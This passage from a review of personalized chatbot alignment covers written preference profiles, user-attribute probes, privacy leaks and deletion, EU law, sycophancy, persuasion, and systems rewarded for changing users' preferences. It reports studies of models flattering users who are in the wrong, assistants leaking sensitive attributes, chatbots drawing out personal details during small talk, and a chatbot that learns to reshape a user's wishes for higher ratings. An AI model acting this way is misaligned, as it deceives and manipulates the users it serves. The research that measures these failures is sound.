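All of this concerns choices between existing options. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness, clarity and emotional resonance, but did not test them on people. Those dimensions captured only 6 per cent of the variation among answers, compared with about 15 per cent for films and dilemmas. To personalize a chatbot, a developer would also need a language model to turn the weights into an answer, and that answer could again depend on things other than the weights.

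### A stated preference step in a language model

AlignXpert does include the model that writes the answer. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026; not the P-RLHF team) trained two versions from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One reads the user's data directly. The other reads only a list of stated preferences, so it meets the condition that the user's history can affect the answer only through that list.

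To produce the list, another language model labels each item in the user's data as positive, negative or neutral on 90 dimensions. These include personality traits, psychological needs such as autonomy, concern for honesty, and interests such as camping and stationery. The program averages the labels for each dimension, counting positive as 1, neutral as 0.5 and negative as 0. If two items are positive and one is neutral, the average is 0.83. The program adds a preference to the list only when the average is high or low enough.

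In one example, a parent asks for advice about a ten-year-old daughter with learning difficulties. The stated preferences include "Low Agreeableness", "Concise communication style" and "Dislikes emotions", and the answer that counts as preferred is rudely curt. A developer can at least see which of the stated preferences encourage such an answer. The parent would find the list harder to check, because "Dislikes emotions" could refer to a topic, a style of writing or a personality.

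Li and colleagues then tested how often training moved each version towards the answer that the user preferred. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Data about the user | Read directly (%) | Turned into stated preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 59.6 | 57.8 |
| Choices between comments | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Written description | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| Mixture | 75.2 | 71.1 |

On the mixture, explicitly stating the inferred preferences lowered accuracy by about four points. When Li and colleagues replaced the inferred preferences with correct ones, accuracy rose from 71.1 to 91.4 per cent, and they conclude that the main weakness is in inferring preferences rather than acting on them. Developers can't diagnose direct conditioning this way because it has no intermediate step to replace.

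The size of the improvement is misleading, though. The "correct" preferences came from comparing the two answers in the test question, so they included information about how the winning answer differed from the losing one, which even perfect knowledge of a person wouldn't provide. The written descriptions have the same flaw because a language model wrote them after comparing the same two answers. This probably explains why both versions did so well with descriptions, and it makes the results for comments and choices more informative. Stating the preferences lowered performance by 1.8 points on one of these and raised it by 1.2 on the other.

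Even these results are somewhat artificial. The forum data were anonymous, so Li and colleagues assembled each "user" from similarly labeled comments that different people may have written. They also chose comments that agreed with the test answer on at least one dimension, so these users are more consistent than real people.

A user who read the inferred lists would also find many claims supported by little evidence. Only 36 per cent of the positive preferences and 42 per cent of the negative ones matched the correct labels, although the lists included more than 80 per cent of the preferences they should have. Li and colleagues attribute the low precision to the model inferring preferences from weak evidence when it should have answered "neutral". Some of the extra preferences might still have been right, because the correct label was neutral whenever the two test answers did not differ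 on a dimension. For example, a user's interest in camping would not show up in a choice between two answers about tax.

Stating preferences made the model easier to redirect on one of two test sets. Li and colleagues reversed the preferences in the users' data and measured how often the model's ranking of the two answers also reversed. On their own test set, rankings reversed 51 per cent of the time with stated preferences and 37 per cent with direct conditioning. On P-SOUPS, which has simulated users, the figure was about 60 per cent for both versions. Three ordinary language models reversed between 3 and 15 per cent of their rankings across the two sets. Even with stated preferences, nearly half of the rankings on the first set stayed the same after a complete reversal of the preferences, a far bigger change than a user would make by editing a line or two.

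Results on other data were mixed. Stating users' preferences explicitly raised accuracy from 63 to 82 per cent on P-SOUPS, whose preferences about expertise, informativeness and style are not among the 90 dimensions. On PRISM, which has real users, it lowered accuracy from 68 to 56 per cent. Li and colleagues found that many choices in PRISM reflect widely shared preferences, such as for a friendlier answer, so a detailed list of personal preferences may have added little. Four human annotators also compared the two versions on the main test set, judging on behalf of its invented users. They preferred direct conditioning in 49 per cent of cases and stated preferences in 40 per cent, and the rest were ties.

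The method also assumes that a person's preferences don't depend on the conversation. Like other methods that give each person a single profile, it therefore works poorly for someone who wants candour on one subject and comfort on another.

### Whether the profile is worth writing

A written profile takes time to produce and may be wrong, so a developer needs to know whether it improves on the examples it came from. Tang and colleagues examined this in *WikiPersonas*, and a later version of their paper asks the question in its title: *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?*

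The study's dataset covers 50 famous people, chosen because the public record gives some idea of what they want. GPT-4 wrote questions that each person might ask, half of them specific to that person and half on subjects the famous people disagree about, such as politics and diet. A small model, Zephyr-7B, wrote several answers to each question, and GPT-4 chose the one it predicted the person would prefer. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choices 78 per cent of the time. None of the famous people took part, so the dataset records GPT-4's predictions of what they would ask and prefer.

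Tang and colleagues gave some versions of the model examples of each person's preferred answers, and gave others a profile that Zephyr or GPT-4 had written from such examples without knowing the person's name. GPT-4 also wrote profiles after learning the name, and these served as a rough upper limit.

The anonymous profiles were scored by their word overlap with the profile that GPT-4 wrote when it knew the person's name. Zephyr's profiles scored 0.23 against the right person's profile and 0.22 against a random other person's. They read like descriptions of somebody but contained almost nothing specific to the individual. GPT-4's scored 0.29 and 0.26, a larger but still small difference. Word overlap is a crude measure, since two accurate descriptions can use different words. Still, a developer who only checked that the profiles were fluent would have missed the lack of individual detail.

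Adding a profile to the prompt did not help the untrained Zephyr. Its answers won an average of 42 per cent of comparisons with the other versions when it had GPT-4's profile and 48 per cent when it had none. Profiles did help after Tang and colleagues trained the model on many people's choices together with their profiles. In a test on 100 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model with a profile beat the same model without one in 68 per cent of comparisons for people outside the training data.

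The quality of the profile mattered too. With new people, the trained model did best with the profiles based on the person's name and with the name itself, but neither would help with someone who isn't famous. Among the other methods, GPT-4's profiles beat Zephyr's, and Zephyr's beat raw examples. GPT-4's profiles also gave the model less to read with each request, averaging 209 words compared with 536 for just two examples. User embeddings from variational preference learning did well on the personal questions and badly on the divisive ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that embeddings represent contrasts poorly, so "I like" and "I don't like" the same thing end up close together.

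For small models, writing a profile can be worth the effort if a capable model writes it and the answering model has learned to use it. The experiment doesn't show that the profile has to be a faithful explanation, because a profile can improve answers by indicating a general type of person, even if half its sentences are false.

The model's scores on general tests of safety, reasoning and factual accuracy varied by up to 10 per cent depending on whose profile it was trained with. Without a profile, the scores returned close to those of the original Zephyr, so a developer could switch personalization off for a factual question by leaving the profile out. Tang and colleagues did not report what happens when a user deletes only one sentence of the profile.

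### Reading the model's own estimate of its user

A chatbot can form an impression of its user even if no one asks it to write a profile. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind POPI or PAL, looked for such impressions inside an open Llama model. They trained linear probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations during a conversation. For a yes-or-no attribute, a probe has the form

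P(attribute) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers fitted to conversations in which the attribute is known. Their dashboard displays the estimates beside the chat and updates them as the conversation goes on. The user can also change an estimate, which the program then enforces by activation steering.

Shifting the activations is important for interpretation because a probe can find information that is present in them but has no effect on the answer. If the shift changes the answer in the expected way, the model was probably using something close to what the probe measures.

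Suppose a user's written profile says "expert in tax law, wants technical detail", but she types short messages full of spelling mistakes on her phone. The probe might estimate that she has little education, and the model might simplify its answers accordingly. Her profile would be readable and accurate, but editing it wouldn't remove the cause of the simpler answers. Withholding her history wouldn't help, because the cues are in the message the model has to answer.

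When a probe and a profile disagree, the profile may be wrong, the probe may be wrong, or the model may have processed the profile without using it. A developer can distinguish the last case by editing the profile and checking whether the probe's output and the model's answers change. If neither changes, the model is not using the profile. If the probe's output changes but the answers don't, the probe is measuring something that doesn't affect the answers.

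The dashboard shows demographic attributes. A similar display for values would be harder to build because researchers would first need people whose values they already knew, as with the vectors in *Personality Latents*. The dashboard also requires access to the model's activations, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders.

### Describing a whole population

Readable descriptions can also cover groups. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues describe what large groups of people prefer when they compare chatbot answers. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each pair of answers with only a few active features, which tend to be easier to name than the numbers in an ordinary embedding. A language model writes a description of each feature, and a statistical model then estimates whether people tend to choose answers that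 have more of it.

Movva and colleagues start with the ways in which the answers actually differ and name those differences afterwards, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues start with plausible reasons for a choice and look for them in the embeddings. Movva and colleagues are therefore more likely to find a preference that nobody thought to suggest, but starting with reasons makes it easier to ignore differences that no one would care about. Researchers also found VISTA's main axis, which runs from religious to secular answers, in the data before naming it.

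Across seven datasets, Movva and colleagues found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict. Preferences differed a good deal between groups. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, whereas PRISM raters tended to mark them down. Users of LMArena, a site where visitors vote on anonymous chatbots, often voted against refusals, including when the alternative was toxic. A developer would want to know that before training a model on those votes, but could not have learned it from a single reward score.

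A population description avoids some of the difficulties of a personal profile. It rests on thousands of choices instead of a handful, so chance has less influence, and the developer can check it without profiling anyone. But it describes a tendency that individuals may not share. PRISM's participants disliked jokes on the whole, though some presumably enjoyed them.

Movva and colleagues also combined the two levels by learning how much weight each annotator gives to some of the shared features, which improved predictions of individual choices. PAL also gives each person weights on something all users share, but the weights in Movva and colleagues' method apply to named features, so user 2 could find "gives frank criticism" on her list and change its weight.

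## Privacy and people's control over what is inferred

User 2 can correct a readable list of her preferences, but anyone else who obtains the list can read it too. It may include inferences about her religion, health or politics, even if she has never mentioned them to the chatbot.

An invented user, Leo, makes three requests to a chatbot over several months. He asks for help moving a Friday meeting in December so that he can be home by half past three. He asks for a dinner menu for eight without pork or shellfish. He also asks for a note requesting two days off from his son's school in September. Together, the requests suggest that his family is Jewish and observant, although he never said so.

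Bayes' rule shows how quickly such hints add up. Suppose one user in 50 comes from an observant Jewish family, and these users are 10, 5 and 20 times as likely as others to make the three requests. If the requests are otherwise unrelated, the probability that Leo belongs to this group rises from 2 per cent to 17 per cent after the first request, 51 per cent after the second and 95 per cent after the third, although no single request would make it likely. The conclusion may also be wrong, since Leo could be cooking for his in-laws, and a false record of someone's religion can do as much harm as a true one.

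### Inferring attributes from ordinary text

An early study, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), measured how well language models infer personal attributes from people's writing. Nine models read comments by 520 Reddit users and inferred eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. The models' first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, and one of their first three guesses was right up to 95 per cent of the time. GPT-4 inferred that one commenter was in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used there. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

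The correct answers came from the researchers, who read the users' comments and sometimes searched the web for clues. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful human readers, who may have been wrong about some users. The researchers also chose forums where personal details were likely to come up, so a typical user may reveal less. Still, even if the accuracy is somewhat overstated, the lower cost makes profiling thousands of people affordable.

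Removing names and places from the text did not solve the problem, because the models could still use regional slang and other indirect clues. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steered conversations towards personal details while appearing to make small talk. A company could similarly misuse the questions a system asks to learn a user's values.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) compares open models and finds that larger ones in the same family generally infer people's attributes more accurately. Newer and larger models are not always better, however. Gemma-4-12B was more accurate than the larger Qwen3-14B.

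### When the assistant gives the user away

A personal assistant also writes to other people on the user's behalf, and its messages can reveal what it has stored. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten invented users and ten everyday tasks, such as booking a hotel or arranging a company dinner. Each user's memory contained 27 ordinary statements, and the researchers added three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, Judaism or financial distress. The assistant then answered a routine message from a third party, and a second model tried to guess the attribute from the reply.

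The researchers counted only tasks the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records. To correct for lucky guesses, they subtracted the rate at which the guesser was right when the records were missing. In the table, "named" means the reply stated the attribute outright, and "inferred" means the guesser's first guess was right.

| Model | Named (%) | Inferred (%) | Named, with privacy instruction (%) | Inferred, with privacy instruction (%) |
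|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 | 0.9 | 14.6 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0 | 53.7 | 2.9 | 23.9 |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 14.7 | 33.4 |

When told not to overshare, three of the five models almost never named the attribute, but all five still left clues. For example, an assistant might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, or tell a conference organizer that the user must be back before sundown on Friday. The instruction lowered the share of tasks completed correctly by at most 2.3 percentage points. Making GPT-6.1-Sol reason for longer did not reliably reduce the clues further.

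These figures are a worst case, because the assistant wrote five replies for each case and a single revealing one counted as a leak. The chance that any one reply reveals a private attribute is lower. The users were also synthetic, and the guesser was another language model that had been told to look for private attributes, whereas most hotel clerks would not be looking for them.

How often the model gave away the attribute also depended on the form of the memory. With the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol gave it away in 14.0 per cent of cases when the memory stated it in a single sentence, such as "The person has type 1 diabetes", and in 21.0 per cent when the memory held detailed records, such as a tax deduction for insulin. Deleting the name of the condition from those records lowered the rate only to 20.6 per cent. A short written profile may therefore leak less than the history behind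 it, probably because it gives the assistant fewer details to act on. Without the privacy instruction, though, the single sentence made the model more likely to name the condition outright.

Hiding the profile doesn't prevent this kind of leak. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies outsiders who can send an agent ordinary requests but can't see its records. If the agent keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, an outsider can guess that its records describe the user as vegetarian. The researchers scored such guesses from 0 to 1, based on both the share that were correct and how much of the stored information they covered. Their method scored 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the best earlier method.

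The method also worked on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, scoring 0.50 on average after at most three requests. That test covered only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had confirmed that the service had retained each one, so it doesn't show how much of a typical user's profile would leak.

Defences that checked each answer separately left about 65 and 90 per cent of the leakage in place, because answers that are harmless separately can be revealing together. A stricter defence, which withheld choices that personalization had changed, leaked less but made the agent worse at its personalized tasks. Li and colleagues point out that the changes that make an answer useful to the user often also reveal something about him. The systems they tested stored text and graphs, but an embedding should leak in the same way if it affects the agent's choices.

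### Which inferences people accept

People do not object to every inference. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could conclude from their conversations. Each participant uploaded an exported chat history to a research tool, which extracted factual observations and linked each one to its source message. The tool then combined related observations into inferences about the person's identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Each inference came with a confidence score and a sensitivity estimate.

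In the researchers' example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note to her manager. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again but can still send a client some work that evening. The tool infers from this that she may have an ongoing health problem and, with 78 per cent confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

Each participant chose six inferences that stood out to them, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining one in each category. The 18 participants rated 12 inferences each, except for one who had only 11, giving 215 ratings in total. The average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, and participants reported more curiosity than distress. They considered 77 per cent of the inferences accurate. Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

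People's comfort with an inference depended on how surprising it was as well as how intrusive. Inferences that were both surprising and intrusive had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for intrusive but expected ones. One participant had not realized that the system could work out from earlier conversations that she might be socially isolated. Others objected to accurate conclusions that seemed unnecessary or belonged to another part of their lives. One man who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about his family.

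Some of the inferences were wrong because the tool misinterpreted why the text was in the chat. It took a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, and it treated a single request as a habit. A system that infers values could easily make the same mistake, for example by inferring a student's politics from a request for help arguing against immigration in a class debate.

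Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used the inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Some participants feared that advertisers would exploit their weaknesses. Inferences about relationships caused more discomfort than those about interests.

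Participants wanted to correct false inferences and to keep some true ones from being shared. They also wanted conclusions about temporary circumstances to expire, and some wanted the platform to ask before sharing anything with a third party. The link to the original messages helped them judge whether an inference was fair. Monteiro and colleagues therefore propose letting users accept or reject an inference when the system forms it, correct or restrict it later, and approve each recipient and purpose. They acknowledge that asking for permission at every step could become a burden.

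The study had few participants, who lived in the United States and were unusually familiar with AI. They may also worry less about privacy than other people, since they were willing to upload their chat history to a research tool. The inferences came from that tool rather than from ChatGPT's own records, so the study doesn't show what OpenAI infers or keeps.

### Why deleting an entry may not be enough

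Current assistants let people read and delete saved memories. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) compares these controls in three products, using their documentation and a few test conversations.

| Assistant | What the user can delete | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whole conversations and items in its memory summaries | A fact reappeared after the user asked the chatbot to forget it |
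| Copilot | Whole conversations and individual saved facts | A deleted fact remained in the chat history, and the chatbot referred to it again |
| Gemini | Whole conversations and individual prompts | Later replies still contained clues to what the user had deleted |

According to OpenAI's documentation, removing a piece of information may require deleting the entire chat in which the user shared it or the chatbot referred to it. These controls apply to messages and saved facts, but participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to act on the conclusions drawn about them. Consumer assistants mostly offer a single opt-out, so users can't choose, for example, to let the assistant keep something but not show it to advertisers.

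Ohrimenko illustrates the problem with the example of a user who tells a chatbot that he lives in Paris. The chatbot acknowledges this in message 2, and its replies in messages 4 and 8 contain details from which a reader could deduce the city. If the user deletes only the two messages that mention Paris, a chatbot that reads the later replies can still deduce the city and repeat it.

To delete the fact properly, the system has to know which messages influenced which replies. Ohrimenko defines the set of messages to remove as

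Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ written with m in its context

Here m is the message to delete, and a reply's context is the set of messages the model read before writing it. If the model read message 1 before writing replies 2, 4 and 8, and no other reply had any of these in its context, then Dep(1) contains messages 1, 2, 4 and 8. This strict rule removes a reply even if the deleted message had no effect on it. If the model reads the whole conversation before each reply, deleting an early message means deleting every reply that came after it.

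Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, gives the model at most the five past messages most relevant to each request. It records in a graph which messages were used for which request, and follows these links when the user deletes something. In one test, 100 invented people each told a chatbot ten facts and later asked it to forget one. With ordinary memory, gpt-5-nano still answered 98.5 per cent of the questions about the forgotten facts correctly. With DeLLM it answered 2.5 per cent correctly, close to the 1.7 per cent with no memory. It still answered every question about the other facts.

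On another dataset, the ordinary chatbot answered questions about facts more accurately after users had asked it to forget them, probably because the requests repeated the facts. Deleting every message that resembles the request is a poor substitute for tracking the links. In a smaller test, this approach matched DeLLM's deletion rate only by removing so much that accuracy on the facts users wanted to keep fell from 100 to 25.8 per cent.

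The graph does not record links between a user's own messages. If the man in Paris has also mentioned that he runs beside the Seine, that message remains unless the search for related messages finds it. The experiments also used small models and short, simple facts.

A value profile is inferred from many messages, so deleting one message may not remove what was inferred from it. If Leo deletes his request for a menu, a profile entry such as "keeps Jewish dietary rules" may remain. Ohrimenko suggests recording which messages a summary came from and rewriting it without the deleted ones. A developer could also recompute a vector like Persona-Plug's from the remaining history, but with P-RLHF the deleted choices have already shaped the language model. Persona-DB makes deletion harder still because its join copies a user's data into the pools it uses for similar users.

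### Inferred beliefs in EU law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferences about people as well as what they disclose. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It also defines profiling, which includes automatically using personal data to predict someone's preferences, interests or behaviour. A value profile linked to a user's account is personal data, and inferring it automatically is profiling. The same is probably true of an embedding, since neither definition requires that people can read the data.

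Article 9 gives stronger protection to data "revealing" political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and certain other characteristics. It prohibits organizations from processing such data unless an exception applies, for example when the person has given explicit consent or has clearly made the information public.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2022, in case C-184/20, that this protection extends to information that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, appeared online. Readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In case C-252/21, which concerned Meta, the Court added in 2023 that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a company that inferred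 someone's religion could not defend itself by showing that the inference was wrong.

On this reasoning, Article 9 would cover a stored note that Leo is Jewish, even though he never said so. A note that he wants an honest assessment of his work would be ordinary personal data. A high score for tradition is harder to classify, because it might reflect religious practice or only a fondness for family customs. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to raw chat histories. Something about health, religion or politics could be deduced from almost any long history, so under a broad reading most chatbot conversations would count as sensitive data.

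In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would change the GDPR's definition of personal data and add an exception to Article 9 for some sensitive data in AI systems. As published, the proposal did not limit Article 9 to beliefs that people state directly.

The GDPR also gives people the right to see their data, correct errors and, in many cases, have the data erased. The rights to see and correct data are much easier to exercise with a written profile than with an embedding.

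### Who else can read the profile

A one-page written profile is quick to read, which helps the user correct it but also helps other people misuse it. A thief can copy it in a second, and an employer or a jealous partner with access to the account can read it in a minute. A government looking for supporters of the opposition could demand the profiles and search them for a phrase. Reading thousands of chat histories would take far more work, and an embedding would be of little use without the model that interprets it.

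However, not writing a profile protects users less than it might seem. Staab and colleagues showed that anyone who has the chat history can use a language model to write one cheaply. Not writing a profile also leaves the model's internal estimates of its user in place. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that probes like those behind the dashboard identified users' characteristics in real conversations with 80 per cent accuracy on average. If a company keeps the history but refuses to write a profile, most of the risk remains and users have no profile to correct.

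The case for a written profile is therefore strongest when the profile replaces the history. The system could keep a few sentences that the user has approved and delete the messages behind them. The profile would also omit topics such as religion unless the user asked for them. But the participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study used the original messages to judge whether an inference was fair, and deleting the messages would remove that evidence. As a compromise, the system could show the relevant messages when it first proposes an inference, let the user decide whether to accept it, and then delete the messages.

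Keeping the profile on the user's device protects it from the company that runs the model. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) tests a system in which a large model on a server drafts text and a smaller model on the device adapts it to the user. An attacker who saw only what reached the server guessed the user's attributes correctly 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent from the request alone and 100 per cent from the full profile. Nearly all the remaining leakage therefore came from the request, which local storage can't hide. Local storage also doesn't protect against someone who has unlocked the phone, or against clues in the messages the assistant sends.

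Short retention limits what a thief or a government can obtain and prevents the system from using an old conclusion about someone for years. It would suit user 2, whose wish for comfort may be temporary. However, the system has to learn lasting values again, by asking more questions or making more mistakes. The expiry date also has to apply to the conclusions drawn from the data. If the company deletes Leo's messages after 30 days but keeps his profile indefinitely, it still holds the most sensitive information.

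People can't give informed consent to an inference they don't expect. Leo might agree to let a chatbot "remember helpful details" without realizing that these could include his religion. Showing him the three messages and asking him at the moment of inference would let him make an informed choice, although frequent requests would lead him to click "yes" without reading. Leo's consent also doesn't settle whether the chatbot may make inferences about other people he mentions. The three messages suggest his son's religion too, but no one has asked his son for consent.

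## Flattery, manipulation and changing preferences

Suppose Leo's profile is accurate, he has read and approved every line, and nobody has stolen it from his phone. It can still work against him, because the information that helps a chatbot answer him well also shows what he would like to hear and which arguments might persuade him.

In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) weighs the opportunities and risks of language models having theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think, feel and want. A chatbot with this ability could work out whether someone who types "Help me file my tax return" wants an adviser, a lesson or a completed form. Street thinks this ability might also make models less uniform when they are trained on feedback pooled from thousands of people. But more accurate inferences also make it easier to deceive and manipulate users, and a chatbot that predicts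 how an answer will make someone feel may please them now while undermining their longer-term goals. Her example is a voter who wants the best candidate for his community but prefers answers that don't challenge his political biases. Street ran no experiments, but other researchers have since measured some of these risks.

### Telling users what fits their views

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Training gives the model some tendency to agree, and a profile can make sycophancy worse by indicating what the user would like it to agree with. If Ruth, the library user, says that anyone who votes to close a branch must hate children, a model with a profile describing her devotion to public services may be more likely to agree.

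In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. Five models then answered ten requests for advice about personal disputes, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". A Reddit forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault on their part. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers when the model had no information about the student, and the change in percentage points when it had the student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them.

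| Model | No information (%) | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the student.

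The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the model a student's conversations brought its explanations closer to the student's views only when it could infer those views accurately, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This kind of sycophancy therefore gets worse as the model's inference improves.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether any profile has this effect or only the user's own. They generated 3,298 messages, each tailored to a particular invented person and designed to draw unwarranted agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Placing that person's profile just before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus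 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate slightly. Because every message was written to provoke flattery, these figures don't show how often the models flatter real users.

The same researchers looked for what causes the tendency to agree. In three datasets of human choices, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when the user was right. Automated judges may contribute too. When Claude Opus wrote marking schemes for various desirable values, its scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A chatbot could interpret "values harmony" in a user's profile the same way.

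Memory can also preserve a user's mistake without its correction. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception or a dubious moral rule, then asked models a related question. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the one the user's rule implied in 5.7 per cent of cases when it had the whole conversation, and in 18 to 41 per cent when it had only the notes extracted by one of three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the rate stayed below 4 per cent. The notes tended to keep what the user had said and drop the assistant's objections. With one of the systems, Mem0, the rate on moral questions fell from 42 to 7 per cent if the user had accepted the correction. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation or summarizing the whole exchange also reduced the problem.

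The moral result is awkward for personalized alignment because the model was following a rule that the simulated user had endorsed, which is close to what a value profile is for. Bensal and colleagues count it as a failure because they chose moral questions on which most people agree. One way to separate flattery from personalization is to look at what the user is asking. If user 1 asks which of two endings would suit the kind of novelist he wants to be, the answer depends partly on his values. But if he asks whether his opening chapter is slow, his values should affect only how the chatbot words its answer. *PersistBench* (2026) bases its tests on this distinction. It pairs objective questions with memories that contain false or extreme opinions, and no question calls for an answer from the user's point of view.

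In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured tone and substance separately in nine models. Personas made the answers more emotionally validating and more hedged, but when people asked for advice, the models challenged their assumptions more often with a persona than without one. Personas did not affect whether the models blamed people for their behaviour in personal disputes. In debates, they made the models more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl assigned the personas at random, and the personas described demographics and personality rather than opinions on the question. That may explain why the results are milder than those for profiles matched to the message.

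These findings are the best evidence against the claim that personalization inevitably produces flattery, and the small changes in GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus also count against it. A model can use a profile to choose its tone and still disagree with the user, but developers have to test for this, since other models with the same information gave in much more often.

### Using a person's values to persuade them

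Persuasion needs someone who wants the user to believe or do something. Suppose a company wants to take over Ruth's library. Its chatbot could use her profile to find out what she cares about, tell her that the takeover would keep every branch open, and leave out the job losses. It could tell her thrifty neighbour that the same plan would cut his taxes. Both statements might be true, but neither Ruth nor her neighbour could see what the chatbot had left out. Street warns that companies or campaigns could use such inferences to create a desire for a product or a candidate.

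The largest test found that personal information adds little to a model's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a statement before and after on a 0-to-100 scale. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others had trained on such data plus details such as age and party, or used a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Across these methods, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times as much.

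One of the prompts told the model to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. This is close to the method that worries people, but it was less effective than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

AI's overall persuasive effect is much larger than the part that comes from personalization. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. But these experiments compared AI with people and did not compare models with and without a user profile. The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces, because when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Human persuaders who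 relied mainly on stories, open questions or the other person's values were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

Less reassuringly, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The 2026 paper suggests that the studies may disagree partly because they define personalization differently. Advance information about people could also add little in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, since people reveal a lot about themselves during a conversation.

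None of these studies measured how much an assistant could persuade someone over months of daily use. In the 2026 experiments, the effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, so lasting influence may depend heavily on how often the persuasion happens. A profile could also help a campaign choose whom to approach and when, which an average over randomly assigned conversations doesn't capture. On current evidence, though, banning the use of profiles for persuasion would leave most of AI's persuasive power intact.

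### Making people easier to satisfy

A system that aims for high ratings can get them by serving a user's preferences better or by changing those preferences into ones that are easier to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that developers who assume preferences are fixed can accidentally reward a system for changing them.

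Suppose a chatbot answers user 1, the novelist who wants candour, on two days, and its developers train it to maximise his total rating. He rates its candid answers only 6 out of 10, because good criticism is hard to write, and its comforting answers 4. But if the chatbot tells him on the first day that critics always envy real talent, he will start to want comfort and will rate a comforting answer 9 on the second day.

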